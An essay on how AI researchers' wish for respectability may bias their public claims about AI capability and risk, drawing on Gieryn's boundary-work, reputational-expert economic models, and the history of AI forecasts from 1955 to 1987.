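# How researchers' pursuit of respectability shapes public claims about AI capability and risk

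## Respectability and the boundary of serious science

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) tell the public what their systems can do, what later systems may do, and how dangerous those later systems could become. Governments, investors and newspapers rely on these statements because few people outside the field can check them. Researchers also want respectability, which means being regarded as serious scientists by the people who control jobs, funding, publication and public trust. That wish may lead them to say more than the evidence supports, or less. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist with fifty years in AI, complained in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that concern for "respectability" had made the field timid and had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers".

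Nilsson remembered that many computer scientists considered AI a "fringe activity" that lacked rigor and sheltered charlatans. When Nilsson interviewed for a job at the research institute SRI in 1961, a researcher there advised against joining the work on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units) because it was "premature" and could damage Nilsson's reputation. Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems, though the warning may still have been sound career advice in 1961. Later, when AI had some solid results, Nilsson heard colleagues argue that the field should not risk its new standing. In Nilsson's account, this led to more work on "weak AI" and less on "strong AI".

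The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to name two positions about the mind. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because a program lets a psychologist state and test a hypothesis more precisely. On the strong view, a computer with the right program really is a mind, which Searle thought impossible. AI researchers shifted the meanings, and by the time of Nilsson's book, weak AI meant programs that aid human thought and strong AI meant the attempt to build machines with human-level intelligence. That later sense of strong AI is close to what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Nilsson's complaint is therefore about ambition, since a researcher can pursue human-level performance without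 any opinion on whether the machine would have a mind.

The complaint is one participant's impression, hedged with "I think", and Nilsson was not a neutral observer. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he had already described how the field drifted from general problem-solving towards programs with narrow expertise, and had predicted a revival of the older goal. Nilsson also gives other causes for the retreat in the 2010 book. During the AI winter, when money and interest fell sharply after promises went unmet, companies and agencies with research funds turned to databases, user interfaces, computer networks and data mining, and AI researchers settled for adding bits of intelligence to such systems. Another cause was that weak AI worked while strong AI did not. An outside observer could not tell whether a researcher who gave up on human-level AI for a better scheduling program in 1990 feared for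 their reputation, went where the funding was, or judged correctly that only the scheduling program was within reach.

### Four audiences

Much of a researcher's career depends on peers, who referee papers, sit on hiring committees and decide whose arguments deserve a reply. But not all researchers have the same peers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. A warning that would meet with skepticism in a computer science department may be widely accepted within that ecosystem, and a researcher there could lose standing for playing down the danger.

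Funders give or withhold salaries, equipment and computing power, but taking their money can also make others trust a researcher less. AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have supported campaigns on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers therefore suspect the movement influenced the framing of the survey questions. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. Both points can be true, and a suspicion about funding does not show which answers the funding changed.

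Researchers whom newspapers consult gain attention and the title of expert, but press coverage can also make a subject embarrassing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the idea that AI might threaten human existence first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that media reports continued to draw on the fiction, which deterred some academics from the topic.

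Bold warnings about AI risk can earn scientists official standing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe how a speech to the European Parliament echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. About a year later, in October 2024, the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on existential risk, to chair one of the working groups on its Code of Practice for AI. This does not show that anyone warned of extinction to gain that standing, and Bengio had a high reputation in the field before the warnings.

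### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Overclaiming means stating more about a system's ability or danger than the evidence supports, and underclaiming means stating less. Both depend on the evidence available when the statement was made, regardless of what happened later. Someone who announced in 1970, based on a few toy programs, that machines would soon write working software was overclaiming, even though they now do. Similarly, a forecast that proved too cautious may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

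Claims about capability and claims about risk can each err in either direction:

| | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | A company founder in search of investment who presents a rehearsed demonstration as a finished product | A language researcher, wary of hype, who cites the failures of an old system as if current ones shared them |
| **Risk** | A campaigner who presents a speculative route to human extinction as an established finding | A laboratory scientist who waves extinction away as a film plot and leaves the argument for it unanswered |

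The table describes types, and disputes are usually about which type a real person fits. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for example, a group of AI researchers called the rise of a murderous superintelligence a "well-known Hollywood plotline" and warned that dwelling on it could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and manipulation. Whether they were underclaiming depends on how strong the case for extinction risk was when they wrote. The resemblance to a film doesn't weaken that case, and dwelling on the risk could distract regulators even if the risk is real.

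Claims about capability and risk also influence each other. A system that can do little can do little harm, so a researcher who underestimates capability will tend to underestimate risk. A company selling a product, however, has a reason to claim high capability and low risk. Warnings of extinction imply enormous capability, so a speaker can use them to promote the technology, though an outsider cannot tell from this which speakers are doing so.

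### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for a test that would separate science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a scientific theory must be one that observation could refute. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) instead asked how people draw the line in practice, where it has important consequences. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists publicly distinguish science from what they present as non-science, to gain or protect authority and resources. They emphasize whichever qualities of science make the most useful contrast.

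Gieryn's fullest case is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London. Paid posts in science were scarce, and the biologist Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that no proficiency in biology would "surely be convertible into bread and cheese". Scientists who wanted more posts faced two rivals, the churches and the engineers. The churches had authority over schools and on questions about nature. The authorities called public prayers against a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866, and the Catholic Church in Ireland turned down a request to teach the physical sciences at its university. Engineers and craftsmen had built steam engines and telegraphs with little visible help from science, which made public money for research look unnecessary.

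Tyndall described science differently to each rival. Against religion, he presented it as practical and confined to observable facts, while faith offered comfort and poetry. When he compared science with the work of mechanics, he called it theoretical, because it looked behind the facts for unseen causes. He also said it belonged to high culture, like Homer, and needed no practical use to justify it. This second description mattered for funding. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists who paid for useful research would earn their money back, so a case for state grants had to rest on some value that industry would not pay for. By 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6 per cent of all civil expenditure. Gieryn thinks Tyndall's arguments seem to have helped, though the fact that the spending came after them is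 weak evidence of that.

In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and their critics both called themselves scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull reveal the size of each organ. Their chief advocate, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that he mixed science with religion and politics, that his theory was too vague to be disproved, and that he bypassed experts to appeal to popular audiences. Combe had also claimed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

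Combe lost his dispute with the anatomists. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not give phrenology a section. Physiological psychology still took up a few phrenological ideas, though it did not accept Combe himself. Gieryn shows that the anatomists had reputations and a comfortable division of academic labour to defend. They also had the better evidence, and an account of their interests does not weaken it.

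The third case is a report that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences published in 1982. Officials in the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and they wanted more control over what scientists published. That August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a single engineering meeting. The panel argued that the government should leave university research alone, drawing a sharp line between basic and applied science. It said that university research yields basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware, and that it accounted for a very small part of what had reached the Soviets, with the rest coming from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. The panel blurred that line elsewhere in the report, where it wanted money, by pointing out that American technology rests on this same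 research and that federal funding for it had levelled off some fifteen years before.

Gieryn draws three uses of boundary-work from these cases, and each has a counterpart in AI. Tyndall expanded the authority of science into areas that others controlled. AI researchers do the same when they sign a statement that ranks extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and so claim a voice in national security. The anatomists expelled rivals from science, and a comparison with Hollywood can do the same to colleagues who study extinction risk. The Academy protected scientists' autonomy by blaming outsiders for harm. An AI developer might do the same by treating model-building as research and all the damage as "misuse" by customers.

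Similar lines divide AI research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper suggests that many safety researchers would probably agree with this broad definition, yet in practice they often treat work on some of these harms as marginal or as not safety research at all. The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers have since made a narrower definition dominant. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes this definition as covering misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk and misalignment (systems with aims their makers did not intend), while discrimination, privacy and unaccountable decisions fall under "AI ethics". Neither paper establishes that anyone drew the line for the sake of respectability, and any large field divides its labour somehow. But the division may well affect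 whose warnings reach governents as safety concerns.

*Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* comes closest to observing boundary-work in AI as it happens. The study draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York, who set their own work apart from that of the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco. Their sobriety worked as a selling point, though they drew on the same vision of AI's power to transform the world and profited from it. The interviewees all came from one city's tech scene, and what they said about their rivals cannot establish whether their own claims were any closer to the evidence.

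### What would count against the theory

Boundary-work is a weak explanation because it fits almost anything. Someone can attribute a researcher's prediction of AGI within five years to a desire for funding, or the same researcher's prediction that it will take a century to a desire for the respect of sober colleagues. If the theory can account for either forecast after the fact, it doesn't explain why the researcher made one rather than the other.

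Disputes over explanations that appeal to interests prompted a philosophical study, *Understanding interests and causal explanation*, which uses what its author calls a contrastive counterfactual model. In this model, explaining an event means showing why it happened rather than a stated alternative, by identifying what made the difference. The test for an appeal to interests is therefore whether the speaker would have said something else if the interest had been different.

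Gieryn's theory can be tested because it gives interests a limited role. Science really is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, so scientists can truthfully describe it in different ways. Their interests determine which description they choose. If that is right, a speaker's account of the same work should change with the audience or the rival, in the direction that serves the speaker, even without new evidence. An AI company's scientists would describe a model as a revolution to investors and as a mere tool to regulators in the same month. Claims across a field would shift soon after funding or the threat of regulation changed. It would count against the theory if researchers gave every audience the same account, including audiences that punish them for it, or if their statements changed in response to new results but not when only their funding changed.

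Gieryn's cases meet this standard unevenly. The Academy's report is the strongest, because it moves the line between basic and applied research within a single document while the facts stay the same. Tyndall's two lists are weaker evidence, since a zoologist who explains how wolves differ from dogs, and then how they differ from bears, will also name different traits, and nobody would suspect a motive. In Edinburgh, each party kept to its position, so there is no change to explain. Gieryn also picked all three cases as illustrations, without comparing them to scientists who had as much at stake but described their work the same way to everyone. Nilsson's anecdote is thin, but unlike these cases, it includes the colleagues' own statement that respectability was their reason.

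The theory also doesn't determine who is right. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) examined further episodes, including cold fusion, and found no stable criteria that separate science from non-science. In this later account, people settle a claim's credibility after it has left the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. It follows that a respected scientist's verdict of "not serious" is weak evidence for or against an idea. Combe defended phrenology, which was false, by pointing out that established experts had once denied the truths of Galileo, Harvey and Newton.

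### Sincere disagreement

Gieryn did not accuse any of these scientists of "bad faith", and thought it unrealistic to imagine a cynical profession addressing a gullible public. A simpler explanation, which leaves interests out entirely, is that researchers say different things about advanced AI because they believe different things. Nobody can run a trial on a system that does not exist yet, so the evidence consists of trends, tests on weaker systems and arguments about how stronger ones would behave. Competent people can weigh this evidence differently, and can also disagree about how much of it a person should have before saying anything alarming in public.

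In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant called the public tone of machine learning researchers "wildly out of step" with the belief, attributed to half of them, that their work had a 10 per cent or greater chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Another replied that this framing was wrong because it treats people with conservative standards of evidence as if they shared the alarmed view and were merely making poor strategic choices. The reply has force, because a researcher who writes "10 per cent" when a form asks for a number may put little trust in it, and so see no reason to repeat it on television. A mismatch between survey answers and public tone is therefore not enough to show concealment.

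If sincere disagreement fully explained the differences in what researchers say, a promise of anonymity would change few answers, and opinions would follow training and evidence more closely than employer and audience. Those predictions can be checked, but respectability can slant a field's opinions long before anyone states them, even if everyone then reports their own truthfully. A young scientist who took the advice that Nilsson received in 1961 would have gone into another line of research, learned its standards, and perhaps sincerely told anyone who asked later that neural networks had no future. Those who ignored the advice would have had fewer students and fewer posts to give them.

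Honest caution can also mislead through silence. If most researchers think a danger is possible but consider it improper to discuss dangers without firm data, outsiders will hear little about it and may take the silence as reassurance.

### Two measures of distortion

Distortion can therefore mean a gap between public claim and private belief, or a gap between public claim and evidence. When social pressure makes people say in public something other than what they believe in private, social scientists speak of preference falsification. Overclaiming and underclaiming concern the evidence alone, whatever the speaker believes. For claims in the form of a probability, the relation between the gaps is simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the public claim, *b* the private belief and *e* the probability that the evidence supports. Then

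*c* − *e* = (*c* − *b*) + (*b* − *e*)

The error in a researcher's public estimate is the difference between what they say and what they believe, plus the difference between what they believe and what the evidence supports. In an invented case, the evidence supports a 5 per cent chance of some disaster, and a researcher who privately believes 10 per cent says 2 per cent. The first difference is −8 percentage points and the second is +5, so the public hears a figure 3 points too low. A colleague who believes 1 per cent and says so gives the public a figure 4 points too low. Someone who checks only for hypocrisy would fault the first researcher, even though that researcher's figure was closer to what the evidence supports.

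A field's collective signal, meaning what an outsider would infer from all its public statements taken together, matters more to a government or a voter than any single statement. Individual errors in different directions tend to cancel out in an average, but a shared bias, where many speakers err in the same direction, remains even when more speakers are added. Respectability is a plausible source of such a bias because members of a field answer to many of the same referees, funders and journalists.

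Both gaps are hard to observe. Evidence of private belief comes from anonymous surveys, letters, and what people say after they leave a job, though a person with a grievance or a new employer may shade the truth differently. Measuring the gap between claim and evidence requires judging what the evidence supported at the time, and the people competent to do that are mostly other researchers with reputations of their own. Later events help when the claim was that a machine would or would not do a certain thing by a certain year, but they help much less with probabilities. If a researcher gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the estimate may still have been right. Checking it would take a long series of similar forecasts, to see whether about one in ten of the disasters happened, and nobody can collect such a series for human extinction.

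## Formal models of experts who care about their reputation

Economists have built mathematical models of experts who want a good reputation. The best-known models concern investment managers, policy advisers and forecasters, but their structure also fits AI researchers. An expert has private evidence, decides what to say or do in front of an audience, and gains or loses standing as a result. Economists then solve for an equilibrium, where no expert could do better by behaving differently and the audience understands how experts behave.

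### Herding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market can rationally copy each other's investments and ignore good information of their own, even though this is inefficient for society. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, works through a simple version of the model. Managers A and B each decide whether to invest in something that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about the investment. A smart manager's signal is usually right, while a dumb manager's is random. Two smart managers always receive the same signal, because they observe "a piece of the same truth". B sees A's choice before deciding. Everyone then learns how the investment turned out, and employers revise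 their opinion of both managers.

Suppose A declines to invest, revealing that A's signal was bad, but B's signal was good. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the investment has an even chance of success. The table shows the probability that employers would then give to B being smart, if they assumed that B always follows B's own signal. It uses invented numbers, assuming that half of all managers are smart and that a smart manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time.

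| | B turns out right | B turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B agrees with A** | 65% | 46% |
| **B disagrees with A** | 53% | 13% |

B's reputation suffers far less if B and A are both wrong than if B is wrong alone. B's expected reputation is 56 per cent from copying A and 33 per cent from disagreeing, so B copies A, and nobody else learns about the good signal. Once employers expect this, they can't learn anything about B's ability from B's choice either.

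Disagreement looks bad in this example because two smart managers never disagree. If their signals were independent, apart from both tending towards the truth, B would have no reason to prefer copying. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires smart managers to make some of the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case, which in the simple version is when success and failure are equally likely at the start. If people initially lean towards expecting success and A invests, B will invest too, even with a bad signal that is independent of A's, because success now looks so likely that betting on it gives B the best chance of looking smart. In a long enough line of managers, somebody is certain to start herding.

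The comment also distinguishes reputational herding from statistical herding, in which people copy others because the others' choices contain evidence. An investor with their own money and no reputation to protect might still copy others for that reason. An AI researcher who drops an unusual worry after respected colleagues dismiss it may be protecting a career, or may be learning from people who know more. In both cases, an outsider who sees fifty researchers agree may be seeing the judgement of only the first two or three. Herding can go in either direction, since B would copy a bold leader as readily as a cautious one.

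### Statements that make the speaker look biased

Scharfstein and Stein's managers want to look competent, whereas the adviser in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) wants to look unbiased. The paper's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. A policy maker who heard this would think it more likely that the scientist was racist, and would discount the scientist's advice on other subjects. Even a scientist with no vanity or ambition may therefore recommend affirmative action, so that the policy maker will still listen to their advice on later decisions.

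In the model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser receives a signal that is right more often than not, but not always, and reports 0 or 1. A good adviser, like the decision maker, wants the decision to match the truth, while a biased adviser always wants it to be as high as possible. After the decision, the decision maker learns the truth and revises their opinion of the adviser. The two then repeat the process once with a new question.

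Biased advisers report 1 more often than good advisers do, so a report of 1 damages an adviser's reputation even when it is true. Suppose half of all advisers are biased and always report 1. The other half are good and honestly report their signals, which are right three times in four. If an adviser reports 1 and is right, the probability that they are good falls from 50 to 43 per cent. If they are wrong, it falls to 20 per cent. An adviser who reports 0 is certainly good, even if the report is mistaken.

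A good adviser with a signal of 1 must therefore weigh improving the current decision against keeping influence over the later one. Morris proved that if the later decision matters enough, the adviser's reports contain no information in equilibrium. Good advisers are so eager to report 0 that biased advisers gain little from reporting 1 and start to report 0 too. A report of 0 then no longer shows that an adviser is good.

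The result depends on the audience suspecting a bias in one known direction. If the audience suspects equal biases in both directions, and there are only two possible signals, good advisers can report honestly. The evidence must also be uncertain and impossible to verify, because an adviser who could prove what they had seen would have no reason to hide it. In AI, a reproducible test result comes close to proof, but a judgement about how a future system will behave does not. The suspected bias also varies with the audience, so a researcher can lose standing with some peers for a sound warning and with others for sound reassurance.

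Caring about reputation also has benefits in Morris's model. It can restrain biased advisers, and their reports can help the decision maker identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost honesty depends on the model's parameter values.

### Looking well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied experts who have no stake in the decision and want only to look well informed. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender. The expert receives a signal about the world, which is more informative if the expert is more able, and then makes a report. Later an evaluator sees what happened, compares it with the report and judges the expert's ability.

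In the simplest version, with two possible outcomes and two possible signals, such an expert will be honest only if the outcome is uncertain enough beforehand, even though the evaluator checks the report against the facts. Suppose the average expert's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Honest reporting is possible only if the evaluator starts with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent. If everyone starts by giving some event a 10 per cent chance, an expert whose signal points to the event should raise that to about 21 per cent. The event still probably won't happen, so the expert looks better by predicting that it won't. An expert with the opposite signal makes the same prediction, so the audience learns nothing from either.

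The paper proves that complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium when the expert's signal can take a continuous range of values. If the evaluator believed every report, the expert would choose the report expected to bring the best reputation, and that report usually differs a little from the truth. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as an evaluator with no prior expectations, or an expert whose signal is either perfect or worthless.

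Whether experts are tempted to moderate or exaggerate their views depends on whether they know how able they are. In the paper's main examples, experts who don't know their ability want to shift their reports towards what the audience already expects, because an extreme report suggests a bad signal. Experts who do know their ability may want to exaggerate if the audience expects an honest overall forecast. More able experts trust their signals more and so hold extreme views more often, which makes an extreme forecast look like a sign of ability. If an audience expects human-level AI in 2050, a researcher whose evidence points to 2035 might say 2040 if they don't know their ability and 2030 if they do.

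A rational audience knows about these temptations and discounts the reports, so they convey only coarse information. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the theory, found that experts could use at most two messages, which conveyed the direction of their information but not its strength. A minister could learn from such experts that the danger from AI is greater than people had assumed, but not whether the experts put it at 5 per cent or 50.

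This audience is poorly informed but not misled on average. In the 2006 model, once the audience has interpreted the reports correctly, experts who report more than they believe balance those who report less. Morris's decision maker also loses information but does not lean towards 0 or 1 on average. A systematic error in the public's picture of AI therefore requires listeners who misjudge the speakers' incentives, which these equilibria exclude. Such misjudgment is realistic, since few newspaper readers know what a computer scientist gains or loses by talking about extinction.

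Competition between experts does not restore honesty in the 2006 model. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that experts who care about their standing relative to rivals behave just as they would alone, if their signals are independent and their rewards take a standard mathematical form. That form excludes contests in which the expert with the best reputation gets the entire reward, so the result may not apply to a field where a few famous researchers get most of the attention.

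In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants reported to evaluators, who then compared each report with the truth. As the theory predicts, participants were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain and when the evaluators assumed that reports were always honest. Some other behaviour did not fit the standard theory.

### Private and public opinion

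The economist Timur Kuran studied people whose audience rewards them for holding the right opinions, whatever their ability. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he measures preference falsification against what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures".

*Private Truths, Public Lies*, The New Republic's review of Kuran's book, describes the three factors in his framework. Intrinsic utility is what a person gains from the outcome itself, reputational utility comes from other people's reactions to the stated opinion, and expressive utility comes from speaking one's mind. One person among thousands hardly affects the outcome, so someone deciding what to say mainly weighs reputation against self-expression. In a paper quoted in the newsletter post *Quick Take*, Kuran notes that some people oppose a popular policy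 even though they know they are powerless and will lose standing. There can therefore be a few outspoken dissenters even when everyone else is under heavy pressure.

The reputational reward for expressing an opinion depends on how many others express it, which can make public opinion unstable. Suppose ten researchers all privately consider AI dangerous. The first will say so regardless of what the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first researcher's statement sets off the rest, and all ten speak. Now suppose the second researcher waits for two colleagues instead of one. Only the first researcher speaks, and to an outsider that researcher looks eccentric and the other nine look unconcerned, although all ten still privately consider AI dangerous.

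A small drop in the penalty for speaking can therefore set off a sudden wave of warnings or optimism without any new evidence. This depends on people being unable to see each other's private opinions, which is why a secret ballot prevents falsification. The New Republic's review points out that secrecy also has a drawback, because public scrutiny of judgements is sometimes valuable. Kuran's theory is also about preferences, such as which policy a person favours, whereas a claim about what AI will do is factual. Later events can embarrass the person who made it, which gives some protection against falsification that a policy preference lacks.

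Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, found that research and peer review can also settle into either of two stable states. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements from surface signs of merit. Quick reviewing increases the rewards for research designed to get accepted. Papers of that kind take little effort to produce and add to reviewers' load, which makes quick reviewing more tempting. If both effects are strong enough, the same rules can sustain either exploratory research with careful review or acceptance-oriented research with quick review, depending on where the field starts and how fast each group adapts. Respect can therefore go to the wrong work even if nobody hides an opinion. The paper uses illustrative numbers and is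 meant as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast of what any real conference will do.

### How far a claim moves from the evidence

A simple model can show how competing rewards affect the size of a claim. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers do not come from data. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of *e* per cent that some AI system will be dangerous, and a researcher publicly claims *c* per cent. Each extra point brings a reward *a* for boldness, in attention or funding, and a cost *r* for seeming wild. Moving away from the evidence has its own cost, which grows with the square of the distance and depends on a number *k*. This cost could be a bad conscience or the risk of exposure. The researcher chooses *c* to maximize

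*ac* − *rc* − *k*(*c* − *e*)²

Raising the claim by one more small step gains *a* − *r* per point and costs 2*k*(*c* − *e*) per point. The best claim is where the two are equal, which gives

*c* − *e* = (*a* − *r*)/(2*k*)

With *k* = 0.2, *a* = 6 and *r* = 2, the researcher's claim is 10 percentage points too high. Swapping the two rewards, so that *a* = 2 and *r* = 6, makes it 10 points too low. If the evidence supports 20 per cent, the first researcher says 30 per cent and the second says 10 per cent, even though they have read the same papers and have the same scruples. If *a* and *r* are equal, the researcher reports the evidence accurately, however large the two rewards are.

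Doubling *k* to 0.4 halves the error to 5 points. Presumably *k* is high for a benchmark score that a rival can check next week and low for a forecast about 2060. The same desire for respect should therefore distort long-range claims about AI more than claims about existing systems.

A listener who knew *a*, *r* and *k* could subtract the error from a researcher's claim, but this fails near zero because nobody can claim a negative probability. When caution is rewarded and the error is −10 points, every researcher whose evidence supports a risk of 10 per cent or less will claim zero. A listener then cannot tell evidence for a 1 per cent risk from evidence for a 9 per cent risk, a difference that matters a great deal for a catastrophe.

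The model assumes that researchers know what the evidence supports and deliberately slant their claims. Harsher personal consequences for lying would not correct researchers who sincerely believe their mistaken claims.

### Why more experts may not help

Governments often deal with unreliable experts by asking more of them. This works if the errors are independent. Suppose that *n* researchers each estimate a probability, and that every estimate contains the same shared bias *b* plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how widely they spread. The average of the *n* estimates then has a mean squared error of

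*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Only the second term shrinks as the number of experts grows. With *b* = 10 percentage points and *s* = 20 percentage points, the mean squared error is 100 + 400 = 500 for one expert (a typical error of about 22 points) and 100 + 4 = 104 for a hundred (about 10 points). Adding more experts never brings it below 100. Four experts with the same individual spread but no shared bias would have a mean squared error of 100, slightly lower than that of the hundred biased experts.

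If fifty of the hundred were biased 10 points upward and the other fifty 10 points downward, the biases would cancel and the mean squared error would be only 4. A government may therefore learn more from a few researchers who answer to different audiences than from a large panel with the same referees and funders. But it would need some idea of which way each audience pushes researchers, since adding a second group biased in the same direction as the first would help little.

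### Who speaks

The public can misjudge how many researchers are worried about advanced AI even if every statement it hears is honest and accurate. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers are worried and 60 are not. If worried researchers fear for their standing, perhaps 25 per cent of them speak publicly, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The public then hears from 10 worried researchers and 30 unworried ones, so 25 per cent of the speakers are worried, compared with 40 per cent of the field. If worry instead attracts invitations and interviews, perhaps 75 per cent of the worried researchers speak and 25 per cent of the others. The public then hears from 30 worried researchers and 15 unworried ones, so 67 per cent of the speakers are worried.

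Listeners can correct for this if they know how often each group speaks. If 25 per cent of worried researchers speak and listeners hear from 10, there are 40 worried researchers. If 50 per cent of unworried researchers speak and listeners hear from 30, there are 60 unworried ones. To work out each group's share, listeners need only the ratio of the two rates. Without it, they cannot tell whether worried researchers are a majority or a minority that talks a lot. The same arithmetic applies when worried and unworried researchers answer surveys at different rates.

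### Which case applies to AI

None of this establishes whether AI researchers' public claims lean in either direction. Swapping two symbols in the claim-choice model changes its prediction from overclaiming to underclaiming. Like boundary-work, the model can therefore fit a claim in either direction unless someone measures the rewards separately. Ottaviani and Sørensen also noted in 2006 that a direct test of their theory would require the experts' private information, which is rarely available.

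The models of herding, biased advice and reputational cheap talk are also hard to apply to extinction, because in all of them the audience eventually learns the truth and judges the expert by it. Nobody will be left to credit a researcher who correctly predicted human extinction, and survival would not settle whether a low probability of extinction was right. Audiences have to judge such researchers in other ways, such as by their record on smaller questions or by whether respected colleagues agree with them. Judging them by agreement rewards them for repeating what those colleagues have already said.

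## Promises and backlash, 1955 to 1987

Between 1955 and 1987, AI researchers made many claims about what computers would do within ten years. Such claims are easy to check once the ten years have passed, unlike forecasts of extinction. The field's funding and reputation rose and fell over the same period, so the record gives some evidence of the benefits and harms of overclaiming.

### Naming the field

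The first known use of the term "artificial intelligence" is in a 1955 proposal for a summer study at Dartmouth College, which the mathematician John McCarthy submitted with three colleagues. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a book. Shannon wanted a title that would not seem arrogant, which ruled out any mention of machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers they received "pedestrian", so he wanted the summer study's name to "nail the flag to the mast" by stating its aim openly.

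McCarthy also wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that he found cybernetics too focused on analog feedback, and that he did not want to accept its leader, Norbert Wiener, "as a guru" or have to argue with him. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, although McCarthy's objection was technical as well as social.

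Neither recollection cites money as a reason for the name. The historian Thomas Haigh does, arguing in *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, that AI began as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. If so, the brand won limited support at first. McCarthy hoped to have a model of a thinking machine almost ready to program by the summer of 1956, according to Hertog in Dartmouth's alumni magazine. The Rockefeller Foundation was less hopeful, offering $7,500 of the $13,500 he requested, according to records at the Rockefeller Archive Center. One of its directors called the offer "a modest gamble" on a field that was hard to grasp.

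The name may have helped more later. In 1958, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, asked to start an AI laboratory at MIT. They met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare", which McCarthy considered a benefit of the Dartmouth study. At IBM, however, managers turned against AI in 1959, and McCarthy thought this probably hurt the career of Nathaniel Rochester, another co-author.

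The large sums came in the 1960s from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new branch of the US Defense Department. McCarthy credited AI's growth to ARPA's money and to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade the physicists, mathematicians and biologists on ordinary advisory committees. Respectability among scientists at large therefore mattered less to these researchers than the confidence of a few officials. Because the founders had good connections as well as big promises, their funding is weak evidence that bold claims attract money.

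### Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the most famous promises. Their program, the Logic Theorist, proved textbook theorems in logic by searching through possible steps and discarding the unpromising ones. In a November 1957 banquet address to operations researchers, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a broader claim from the same address, that in "a visible future" computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

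Simon went further in 1960. He wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations", and that they would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He expected that more people would then work as "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" and fewer as scientists and executives. These claims went beyond the evidence of the time, which consisted largely of programs that worked on small formal problems. Alan Turing, who was no sceptic, had suggested in 1950 that educated people would need another fifty years just to accept the idea of a thinking machine.

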